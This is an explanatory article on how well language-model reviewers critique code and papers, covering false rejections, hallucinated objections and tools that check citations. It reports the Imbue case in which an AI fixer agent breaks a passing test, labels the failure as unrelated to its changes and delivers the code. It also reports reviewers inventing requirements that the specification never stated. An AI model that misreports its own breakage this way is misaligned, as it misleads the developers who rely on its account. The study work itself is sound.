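# Requiring evidence-grounded, executable critiques from language-model reviewers

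## What is an evidence-grounded or executable critique?

A language-model reviewer is a language model asked to find flaws in code, a scientific paper or an experiment. Some reviewers work from the text alone, while others are agents that can open files, run commands and read the output. In either case, a person (a programmer, an editor, a researcher) has to decide whether each complaint is right before acting on it.

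That decision takes time. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, which describes a system for reviewing papers, point out that AI reviewers often judge claims without properly checking the evidence, so researchers must do the checking themselves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that they trained at OpenAI, and they write the trade-off as a quantity that each finding should maximise:

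P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. The C terms are the loss that a true finding prevents, the effort of checking a finding and the damage from a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A reviewer that is right 60% of the time then saves its user 17 minutes per finding. At 30%, the user loses 4 minutes per finding. If checking took only 5 minutes, even the 30% reviewer would save the user 6 minutes per finding. Asking for evidence is mainly meant to reduce the effort of checking. It may also raise P(correct), if the reviewer drops complaints it can't find evidence for.

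### The basic terms

An objection is one claimed flaw. "The baseline is badly tuned and the test set overlaps with the training set" contains two objections, and one may be true while the other is false. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking peer reviews, splits review comments into single claims because different parts of a sentence may need different evidence. A false objection claims a flaw that is not there, such as a missing random seed when line 12 of the script sets one. A false objection is hallucinated if it rests on invented content, such as a function that does not exist in the file.

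A free-text verdict, such as "the statistics look unreliable", is an objection or judgement in prose with no evidence that a reader could check separately. Such a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measured this on code with known bugs, using models that are now some generations old. When a model correctly judged code to be faulty, its explanation described the symptom correctly over 90% of the time but named the right type of bug between 38% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. A programmer who trusted the verdict would often have looked for the wrong bug.

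A grounded critique comes with evidence that the reader can inspect. For example, a reviewer might quote the methods section, which reports 112 patients, alongside a table that lists 120. In an executable critique, the reader can also run the evidence, such as a short script that recomputes a mean from the released data and gets 4.1 where the paper reports 4.7. Execution requires the code, data, configuration and logs behind the reported result, but a paper without these artefacts can still receive a grounded critique of its text. If missing code, data or model weights prevent Yue and colleagues' system from testing a claim by execution, it records that as the reason.

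### One flaw, four forms of evidence

In this invented example, a paper reports that a classifier using 25 of several thousand features reaches 91% accuracy on a test set. The code picks those 25 features using every row of the data, including the labels, and only then splits off the test rows. Because the test labels helped determine which features were chosen, the score no longer measures how the classifier would perform on unseen data. This is one kind of data leakage. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, calls feature selection before the split "a particularly common error".

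In a free-text verdict, the reviewer writes "possible leakage". The objection is correct, but the reviewer gives no evidence of a leak and doesn't say where it is or whether it matters. To check, the reader would have to go through the whole pipeline, because data can leak in many places, such as through scaling, filling in missing values, or duplicate rows. Because the reviewer wrote only that leakage is "possible", hardly anything the reader finds could prove the objection wrong.

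In a located critique, the reviewer names two lines and their order. Line 41 runs `SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(features, labels)`, and line 44 calls `train_test_split`. The reader can open the file and check that the selection comes first. The reader must still trust that this file produced the published number, since repositories often contain abandoned scripts, and can't tell how much the leak changed the result.

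A critique that points to specific lines of code can be correct about their order and still concern a flaw that hardly changes the result. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same pipelines on identical splits of eight small tabular datasets, with noise features added so that feature selection could pick irrelevant ones. Selecting features before the split raised ROC-AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, by an average of 1.93 percentage points. The gain was 5.11 points on one small synthetic dataset and negligible on a breast-cancer dataset.

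To measure the leak's effect, the reviewer moves the selection inside the training data, changes nothing else and reruns the code. Accuracy falls from 91% to 78%. If the test set has 200 rows, that is 26 fewer correct answers, and the standard error of either score is 2 to 3 points, so chance in the choice of test rows is unlikely to explain the drop. The reader must still trust that the reviewer made only that change and kept the same split, random seed and settings. The reader also needs to know that the unaltered code gives 91% on the reviewer's machine. If it gives 80% there, the leak accounts for two points and something else, perhaps a different library version, accounts for the other eleven. Yue and colleagues apply a related rule when they run authors' code. They count the output as evidence about a claim only if the dataset, split, metric and evaluated model all match those in the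 claim.

The user guide of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, contains a rerun of this kind that anybody can paste and run. It generates 200 rows with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier can truly beat a coin toss. Selecting features on all rows gives an accuracy of 0.76, while selecting them on the training rows only gives 0.5. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, includes a similar demonstration in which accuracy falls from 93.3% to 51.7%. These demonstrations show how bad the effect can get, but Sharma's average is probably a better guide to an ordinary small dataset.

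The last form is a failing test. The reviewer keeps the test set fixed, shuffles its labels, reruns the paper's selection step and asserts that the 25 chosen features stay the same. In sound code they would have to, because the selection never reads a test label. Here nine of the 25 change, so the test fails. Running it doesn't require knowing the correct accuracy or retraining the classifier.

The reader still has to trust that the test calls the paper's own code, not the reviewer's copy of it, and that the selection step isn't random (running it twice on the unshuffled labels would check this). The reader must also accept the rule behind the assertion, which is easy in this case. But the test doesn't measure how much the leak inflated accuracy, and would fail even if the leak had raised it only from 90.9% to 91%. The test is the more useful of the two executable forms for someone repairing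 the code, because it will pass once the repair is right, but the rerun is more useful for someone deciding whether to believe the 91%.

### Witnesses and oracles

The failing test in the example is a witness, meaning a concrete input together with code that runs it and makes the claimed flaw visible. Here the input is the data with shuffled test labels. Researchers who verify programs mathematically use the word somewhat more broadly. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) defines a witness as an artefact that justifies a verifier's verdict and that others can check independently. It may be a proof that the program is correct or a counterexample, which is an execution in which the program goes wrong. According to *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, the witness should make checking the verdict inherently simpler than the original verification. Executable critiques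 are meant to make checking easier in the same way, since a reviewer may have to search the repository for a long time to find the leak but can then confirm it with one command.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give an exact definition for code that an AI agent has written to solve a benchmark task. Let P be the text of the task, R the repository, G the reference solution and s the agent's submission. R[G] and R[s] are the repository with one or the other applied. A test t is a witness against the submission if

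- t checks some requirement that follows from P,
- t(R[G]) = pass, and
- t(R[s]) = fail.

The reference solution must pass the test because otherwise a model that misread the task could write a test with a wrong expectation and blame the submission for failing it. The test must also be linked to the task text, or it may fail a submission for differing from the reference solution in an incidental way, such as the wording of an error message that the task never specified.

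In this scheme the reference solution serves as the oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run's output is correct or counts as a failure. For a function that sorts numbers, the oracle might be "the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input". Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that it is difficult to tell correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and that without an automated oracle a human must judge.

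Experiments are harder to check than benchmark tasks because a benchmark comes with a reference solution, whereas nobody knows in advance what accuracy a correctly run new experiment should reach. The leakage test needs no known answer because it checks a general rule, that test labels must not affect the selection. When no such rule is available, the reviewer has to decide what result to expect, and models are not reliable at that. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked coding agents to write checks from specifications in ordinary language, and false alarms made up 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. These false alarms came from checks that required things the specification did not. A failing test proves only that the code and the test conflict, so someone still has to read the test to see which is wrong.

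### CriticGPT and the first trained critics

A reviewer's precision is the share of its objections that are true, and its recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. If an experiment has eight flaws and a reviewer raises ten objections, six of which are true and point to different flaws, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Many studies also report a false-positive rate, but they use different denominators. Some divide the number of false objections by all objections raised (four out of ten here), while others divide it by the number of sound items the reviewer examined.

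CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024, already showed the tension between precision and recall. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how models from the GPT-4 family were trained to write natural-language critiques of code that ChatGPT had produced. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the critic learns to write what that second model scores highly. To get clear cases, human trainers inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote the feedback they would have given had they caught the bug (OpenAI, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, 2024). The same person then compared several critiques of the altered code and could easily tell which had found the bug.

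The critic attached each comment to a location, a highlighted passage of the code, but it gave its reasons in free text and nothing was executed.

For their main comparisons, McAleese and colleagues used bugs that ChatGPT had introduced on its own and a human had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 62.8% of cases, and critiques from a person working with CriticGPT to those from a person alone in 60.4%. These figures measure preferences, not the number of true objections, and raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. The separate ratings for invented problems are more informative. CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and people working with CriticGPT were in between. The paper prints one critique of a short encryption program with a warning that at least one comment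 is a hallucinated bug. The caption does not identify which, and a reader without some knowledge of cryptography libraries will have trouble finding it.

McAleese and colleagues also found that critics which invented more bugs caught more real ones. They turned this into an adjustable setting. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

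A larger modifier favours longer critiques, which identify more real problems but also more spurious ones. For a given number of real problems found, teams of a person and the critic raised fewer spurious ones than the critic alone could at any setting.

A smaller experiment tested free-text critiques. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. They failed at a judgement that the tests had already settled, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspected that the critic could not find bugs in problems that hard, so the result does not show that a runnable test would have helped the contractors.

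CriticGPT worked on short snippets and could not navigate a repository, and its makers said that the absolute rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was still quite high. Later reviewers can run code. Trębacz and colleagues, who count CriticGPT among their models but call it unsuitable for practical deployment, gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it had only the code change. Because they added both abilities together, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from execution. A reviewer that runs code may also still give the programmer only a prose comment. Unless the run and its output come with that comment, the programmer is in much the same position as CriticGPT's users were.

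## How often are the objections of language-model reviewers wrong?

An objection can waste a reader's time by being false, true but trivial (such as a complaint about variable names in a script whose results are sound), or unsupported. Most measurements are of false objections because these are the easiest to count. If researchers already know that a piece of code is correct, every rejection of it is an error.

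### Correct code that reviewers reject

The clearest figures come from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the benchmark's 114 designs has a specification and two versions of the code, one that passes the design's simulation tests and one that fails them. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and engineers inserted it by hand in the other 17. The reviewing model saw the specification and one version at a time, could not run anything, and had to answer "correct" or "buggy" (or abstain) with a short reason.

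Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions. Wrong rejections varied far more, with models rejecting between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct versions. Across all models, Mahmud counted 325 wrong rejections and 59 missed bugs, 30 of them missed by Llama 3.3 70B. A low miss rate means little by itself, since a reviewer that rejected everything would miss nothing. GPT-4.1 missed only two of the 114 faulty versions but rejected 67 of the 114 correct ones.

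Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two correct designs, so a high rate of false rejections is not inevitable. The five models with the highest rates, all at least 28.9%, typically wrote fewer than 100 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The other seven typically wrote more than 380.

Mahmud read the wrong rejections and found that in some, the models had misapplied a rule of the language, such as one about how many bits a value has. In others, they had invented requirements about delay, reset style or coding conventions that were not in the specification, or objected to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. All 12 models failed on one design, but the benchmark was at fault because its specification and reference code disagreed.

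A correct rejection can also rest on a false objection. Mahmud had language models compare the reasons behind all 1,309 correct rejections with the real defects, and a person checked every reason the models labelled as a false claim. About 94% of the reasons identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but they objected to a legal construct and never mentioned the reset.

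*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found the same tendency on more than 700 short Python programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. Its five models are older, and their rates are higher. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in HumanEval and 35.9% in MBPP, two of the three benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26.2% and 58.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 57.3% and 74.7%.

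The study also sorted the 4,190 reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed broadly that the logic was wrong or that a step was missing, often without a testable counterexample. In another 14.1% it added a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about speed, style or numerical precision were rare. The prompts asked whether the code met its requirement, which gave the models little reason to comment on style, so a general code review would probably draw more trivial objections. The objections in the largest group were false and often unsupported as well. A reviewer required to name an input on which the code fails could not have done so honestly, because the code was correct.

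### Reasons before and after the verdict

The two studies got opposite results when they asked models to explain their verdicts. In the Python study, the model gave its answer first. GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 58.5% when the prompt also requested an explanation, and to 73.2% when it requested both an explanation and corrected code. On MBPP, the prompt for corrected code raised wrong rejections from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy solutions that GPT-4o accepted fell from 19 to almost none. The prompts affected other models less. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed when it had to explain its verdict, and Mistral Small 3.1 rejected correct code less often.

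Mahmud reversed the order. The model first traced the circuit's signals and timing step by step, and only then gave its verdict.

| Model | Correct designs rejected, verdict first | Correct designs rejected, reason first | Bugs missed, verdict first | Bugs missed, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
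| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 17.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The weaker reviewers gained most, though three of them then missed more bugs. The models that already reasoned at length changed little.

The new prompt changed both the order and the instructions, so Mahmud tested each change separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Putting the reason before the verdict, without the instruction to trace, raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average. Adding the instruction to trace but keeping the verdict first lowered it by 1.3 points. Making both changes raised it by 13.2 points. A model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that follows the verdict comes too late to change it. In one case, Gemma 4 answered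 "correct" and then worked out in its explanation that the circuit computed XOR when the specification was XNOR.

The order of verdict and explanation doesn't account for all the extra rejections, because GPT-4o gave its verdict first under every prompt. The request for an explanation must have changed the verdict before GPT-4o wrote any explanation. The prompt for corrected code may have added to this effect, since it asked for an explanation and a repair only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the code had a fault. Mahmud's experiment can't settle the matter, because even its verdict-first prompt asked for a short reason.

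Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took the majority verdict, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. A user therefore can't recognise a false objection by checking whether the model repeats it.

### How many real bugs reviewers find

These wrong rejections would be easier to accept if reviewers caught nearly every bug, but Mahmud's low miss rates may not carry over to ordinary code review. A reviewer in that test could succeed by answering only "buggy", whereas in ordinary review it has to say what is wrong, and the bug may depend on files outside the change.

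The kind of bug also matters. CriticGPT's trainers inserted many of the bugs they used, and planted bugs can be easier to find. Mahmud tested 12 models on 42 designs, comparing real mistakes with bugs that a program planted by altering a single operator or value. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the planted one in 9 of 504.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from real bugs in the history of software projects. It contains 1,000 proposed changes to open-source projects and 800 to one company's private code. Each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed, either during the original review or after the change was merged. The reviewing agent can explore the whole repository, isn't told that there is a bug, and ranks its objections by severity. It succeeds if the known bug is among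 its top five objections.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 71.9% of the open-source changes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people discovered later. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6, so recall figures go out of date quickly. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on the private code, where reviews more often required knowledge of the wider project.

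The benchmark doesn't grade the agent's other objections. They may describe real bugs that nobody recorded, or they may be trivial or false. If an agent raised five objections every time and succeeded on 71.9% of the changes, its precision could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggest some of the ungraded objections are wrong or unimportant. In a controlled study, reviews by language models increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found but not the number of serious ones. In a study of 4,335 proposed changes in industry, developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones.

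### Reviews of scientific papers

A scientific paper has no test suite to show whether a criticism is right, so Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, check the claims in a review against the reviewed paper. They call a claim hallucinated if it is unsupported by the paper or incorrect with respect to it. This definition includes misreported numbers as well as invented content, but it excludes matters of opinion, so a trivial but accurate complaint is not a hallucination.

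Their taxonomy starts from nine kinds of error:

- wrong numbers
- wrong entities, such as names
- false combinations of separate facts
- wrong attributions
- overgeneralisation
- faulty reasoning
- exaggeration
- errors about time
- errors about meaning in context

Language models divided these into finer types, and human experts decided which overlapping types to merge, leaving 265 categories and subcategories. A language model then rewrote sentences in human reviews so that each contained a chosen type of error. The full collection covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews from two machine-learning conferences.

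HalluPeer measures how well software detects false claims, not how often language-model reviewers make them, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. None of the four existing fact-checking systems tested on whole reviews scored above 0.03 on the Matthews correlation coefficient for detecting whether a review contained a hallucination, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On single sentences, the best prompting method gave a language model relevant passages from the paper and a few worked examples. It scored 0.61, with 82% of its decisions correct. An editor could use this method to choose which sentences to check, but could not rely on it to correct a review. Lin and colleagues also trained a detector on their own data, and it found every hallucination that experts had marked in authentic reviews. However, a detector can achieve such full recall while also flagging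 many sound claims.

Evidence about how authors and reviewers see machine-written reviews comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The reviewing system could run Python to test mathematics and code snippets, and a later step looked for unsubstantiated claims in the draft review.

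The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). So respondents saw a bigger difference between AI and human reviews in trivial objections than in false ones. We can't tell from these ratings what share of the objections was false. The ratings are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and an author may well call a true objection an error.

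Human reviewers make false claims too. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) checked the facts in reviews of 30 papers from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed. A language model compared each checkable claim with the paper. Human reviews averaged 0.32 hallucinated claims each, while reviews by four language models averaged fewer, from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. The machine-written reviews also made more claims, about 32 per review against 23 in the conference's reviews overall, so the difference per claim is even larger.

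This comparison is less favourable to language models than it looks. Duarte and colleagues told the judge to flag only clear fabrications and to pass anything that could come from misunderstanding or bad reasoning. Wrong claims about logic and misread requirements were among the most common reasons for rejecting correct Python code, and the judge would have passed many such errors. The count also includes fabrications in summaries and praise, not only in objections. The researchers suggest that the models may have made fewer false statements because they engaged with the papers more superficially. Still, zero fabrications is the wrong standard for a machine reviewer, since the human reviews averaged about one fabrication for every three reviews.

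### Why the rates cannot be compared

The error rate depends on the denominator, even within one set of results. GPT-5.4 rejected 33 of Mahmud's 114 correct designs, a rate of 29%. It also rejected 110 of the 114 faulty ones, so 23% of its 143 rejections were wrong.

The share of alarms that are wrong depends on how common faults are. Half of the designs in the benchmark are faulty. If only 100 of 1,000 designs were faulty and GPT-5.4 made errors at the same rates, it would raise about 96 correct alarms and 260 wrong ones, so 73% of its alarms would be wrong. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share would rise from 2% on the benchmark to 14%. Engineers need to know this share to decide whether to act on an alarm, but they can't work it out for a real project without knowing roughly how many of its designs are faulty.

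The other studies use different measures. Duarte and colleagues divide by the number of reviews, so a longer review has more chances to contain an error. The AAAI-26 figures are differences between average ratings and are not based on a count of objections. The labels are also inconsistent. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* calls the rejection of correct code a false negative, while Mahmud, who treats "buggy" as the positive answer, calls it a false positive. Comparing their "false-positive rates" would therefore mean comparing accepted bugs with rejected correct code.

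### What a needless objection can cost

A false or trivial objection always takes time to read. If another program acts on the review automatically, the objection can also lead to worse code. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue describes its experiment in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the review. In one task, Claude Opus correctly repaired the way a web browser reads colour values, and all tests passed. The reviewer objected that the repair came without new tests. Claude Sonnet, acting on the review, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It labelled the failure as unrelated to its changes and delivered the code.

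The objection was correct, but the fixer caused damage by changing more than the objection called for. Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the value of a finding has no separate term for this kind of harm, because it counts damage only from wrong findings.

Imbue then took 15 tasks in which the code already passed every test. The reviewer objected to the code in eight of them, and in six of those it asked for more tests. After the fixer acted, one of the 15 solutions was worse. In the wider experiment, the average score did not change significantly and some reviews led to real repairs, so this case shows only that review can make working code worse, not that it usually does.

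Longer comments did more harm when Sonnet, the weaker model, acted on them. In another task, a reviewer raised three points about code that passed 16 of 17 tests. Sonnet changed four lines when given a short summary of the points, and the code still passed 16 tests. When given the reviewer's full reasoning, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code then passed only 8. Over 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after full comments and 19 after summaries. Telling Sonnet it could skip any point it was not confident about was enough to prevent the worst failures. When Opus made the fixes, neither the length of the comments nor the wording of the instruction made much difference.

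## What does citing the exact line or passage prove?

The simplest way to make a language-model reviewer show its evidence is to require a location for every objection. The reviewer gives a file and line number for code, or quotes the exact passage from a paper. Such a citation is the weakest form of evidence, because a program can confirm only that the cited text exists. Someone still has to judge whether the text supports the objection.

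### How a program checks a citation

A typical check has four steps:

1. The reviewer returns each objection with its location and the quoted words in separate fields.
2. A program searches for the quoted words. In a paper, it first evens out spaces, line breaks and hyphens, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF. In code, it opens the exact version that the reviewer saw, since edits shift the line numbers.
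3. If the words are not there, the program discards the objection or sends it back to the reviewer.
4. If the words are there, a person or a second language model reads them next to the objection and decides whether they support it.

Searching for the cited line or passage takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. It catches functions, sentences and numbers that the reviewer invented. Deciding whether the passage supports the criticism is itself a small review, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

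Suppose page 6 of a paper reads "We chose the learning rate on the held-out set." A reviewer quotes this sentence and objects that the authors tuned their model on the test data. The program finds the sentence in the paper, so the objection passes. But page 4 defines the held-out set as 500 examples taken from the training data, and the final test used different examples, so the objection is false even though the quotation is exact. A reader who sees only the quotation will probably believe the objection, and more readily than if the reviewer had quoted nothing.

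The same thing happens with code. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a change that makes a Java program look up a user asynchronously, without waiting for the answer. The reviewing model warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, on the grounds that the code uses `getUserId()` directly. The code does call `getUserId()`, but the change doesn't build or alter any database query. Some of the false objections in Mahmud's hardware test would also have passed a citation check, because a model that objects to a legal language construct can cite the exact line where it appears.

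### Findings linked to numbered messages

Citations are easier to check in transcripts of AI agents, because a program can number the messages before the reviewer reads them. Inspect Scout is an open-source framework for analysing such transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute built it with Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

The example code in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* numbers the messages before defining the question for the language model. In Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners*, the model answers yes or no with an explanation, and the program extracts the message references from that explanation. Clicking a message number in Meridian Labs' results viewer opens the message.

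NIST describes a similar tool from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reviewer models read a transcript, its score and information about the intended solution. For each finding, they return a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. The tool combines the scores of several reviewers. In one set of published results, a finding counted if its average confidence was at least 5.

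A link of this kind can be correct even when the finding is wrong. One example from Meridian Labs looks for refusals without using a language model. It searches the agent's messages for phrases such as "cannot" and "I can't", and records the number of each matching message. A message saying "the file cannot be opened" would also match. The link would lead to the right message, but the user would see there that the agent hadn't refused anything.

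### ProReviewer's review log

Most reviewers that cite evidence do so when they write up their objections. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) has a small model with 8 billion parameters gather evidence as it reads machine-learning papers for review. At each step, the agent sees the table of contents, the passage it opened last and the log it has written so far. Earlier passages drop out of view, so the agent has to log whatever it will need later.

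The log holds three kinds of entry. Claims are assertions by the paper's authors, which the agent marks as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Questions are open, partially answered or resolved. Notes record anything else. At each step the agent adds or revises entries, then opens another section, searches for a phrase or ends the review.

In one case, a paper used a solver that stopped at a time limit, and the agent logged a question about how far the resulting schedules were from the best possible ones. It then read the section on the solver, found that the paper gave no number for this gap, and changed the question to "partially answered". The final review listed the missing number as a weakness, with a tag pointing to the question.

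Every strength and weakness must carry tags that refer to entries in the log. The software rejects a point that has no tag, or whose tag refers to an entry that does not exist. But this check compares the review with the log, and the agent wrote both. In one case the agent marked a question as resolved by citing a table that the paper does not contain. Searching the paper for the table's number would have caught the mistake.

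The log makes reviews more specific. Fang and colleagues replaced it with free-form reasoning and had language models grade the reviews. The score for naming the relevant part of the paper and the exact issue fell from 0.64 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. A specific objection can score well on this measure even if it is false.

Fang and colleagues tested whether ProReviewer finds real flaws using an existing set of 115 papers. Each paper comes in three altered versions, each with one planted logical error: an exaggerated finding, a result that contradicts the conclusion, or a conclusion that no longer matches its result. ProReviewer's final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The best of the other systems, which ran on a model with 397 billion parameters, mentioned 21%. ReviewRL is a fairer comparison because the researchers rebuilt it on the same small model as ProReviewer, with the same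 training stages and rewards. It mentioned 17%.

The design seems to help, but the agent still missed almost three quarters of the errors. The test also doesn't measure false objections, because it counts only whether a review mentions the planted error. The true recall may be slightly lower than 27%, because the language model that judged the reviews sometimes counted a general remark on a related topic as a mention. When people checked a sample of the mentions it had accepted, 12% were wrong.

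Fang and colleagues then read the logs behind 150 of the misses, 50 for each type of error. In about half of the cases with an altered result, the agent had not compared the changed number with the relevant table or figure. For example, it might log a claimed improvement as supported when the table no longer showed one. In 44% of the misses with an altered conclusion, the agent recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the final review in favour of other complaints, such as missing baselines.

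### What the audit of the log found

Two experts also audited the links in ordinary reviews. They took two strengths and two weaknesses from one review of each of 30 papers, which gave 120 points citing 172 log entries. They checked whether the cited entries supported each point and whether each entry was faithful to the paper.

The entries supported 118 of the 120 points (98.3%), but only 150 of the 172 entries (87.2%) were faithful to the paper. Both checks were passed by 101 points (84.2%). Of the 19 that failed, at least 17 cited an entry that supported the point but was not faithful to the paper. The agent made most of its mistakes when reading the paper and writing the entries, before it chose which entry to cite.

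A search for quoted text would have missed some of these mistakes. In one entry, the agent reported an error of 0.5251 for the 70%/70% setting. That number appears in the paper's table, but in the 90%/90% row, and the correct value was 0.5336. Misreading tables was one of the two main kinds of failure, and 60% of these misreadings involved merged or multi-level column headers.

The other main kind of error was an explanation that the paper never gave. One paper reported that its method kept about 55% of the baseline accuracy while cutting computation by 38%. The agent wrote that the paper attributed the limited saving to the attention layers, and the entry even included a phrase from the paper, "redundancy among micro-experts". But the paper used that phrase to explain why accuracy hardly fell at low compression.

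The 15.8% of points that failed the audit is not a rate of false objections, because half of the points were praise and a wrong entry does not always make the point wrong. Correcting the misread 0.5251, for example, does not change the direction of the comparison. A point can also pass both checks and be of little use. One weakness that passed was that a method performs worse on very long sequences and that the remedy needs extra training, but the paper had already reported both the problem and the remedy.

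### HalluJudge: does the comment fit the code?

Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim takes a person's time, so some developers of review tools give the task to a second language model. HalluJudge does this for code review at the software company Atlassian. It receives a review comment and the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. It scores the comment from 0 (every claim fits the diff) to 4 (the claims have no support or contradict the diff). Under the study's definition, a comment is hallucinated if any of its claims lacks support in the diff.

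Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the judge:

- Direct assessment asks for the score and a short explanation.
- Few-shot assessment adds five worked examples, one for each score.
- Multi-step reasoning has the model trace each claim to lines of the diff, look for conflicts and consider whether the diff gives enough context.
- Tree of thoughts has the model argue that the comment fits, argue that it does not, match each claim to lines, and check whether the comment stays within the scope of the change. The model then weighs these four lines of argument.

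For the test, researchers labelled 143 comments that three language models had written about changes to Atlassian's own software. They judged 32, or 22%, to be hallucinated. Tree of thoughts with Gemini 3 performed best, with precision, recall and F1 all at 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Direct assessment with the same model reached 0.82. With GPT-5.1, the four strategies scored between 0.67 and 0.76.

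The published figures are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments, or over several runs. The recall of 0.85 can't be the share of the 32 hallucinated comments that the judge caught in a single run, since 27 of 32 is 0.84 and 28 of 32 is 0.88. If the averages are weighted by the size of each group, a recall of 0.85 means that the judge classified 85% of all comments correctly. A judge that called every comment sound would have classified about 78% correctly.

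Checking comments is cheap, at about $0.014 each with tree of thoughts, the strategy with the best F1. The study's summary pairs that F1 with the often-quoted $0.009 per comment, which is the cost of direct assessment with Gemini 3. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, so checking them all with tree of thoughts would cost roughly $560 a month.

### What the 67% agreement with developers means

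Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's verdicts with the reactions of developers at Atlassian. Of 2,000 comments from three months of ordinary use, 557 had a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. When HalluJudge used direct assessment with Gemini 3, 69% of the comments it passed had a thumbs-up, and it passed 65% of the comments that had a thumbs-up. The reported agreement of 67% is the average of these two figures.

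Developers had given a thumbs-up to 370 of the 557 comments (66%), so the 69% is hardly better than picking comments at random. We can roughly work out how the comments divide from the two shares and the totals.

| HalluJudge's verdict | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share with thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 240 | 108 | 69% |
| Flagged as hallucinated | 130 | 79 | 62% |

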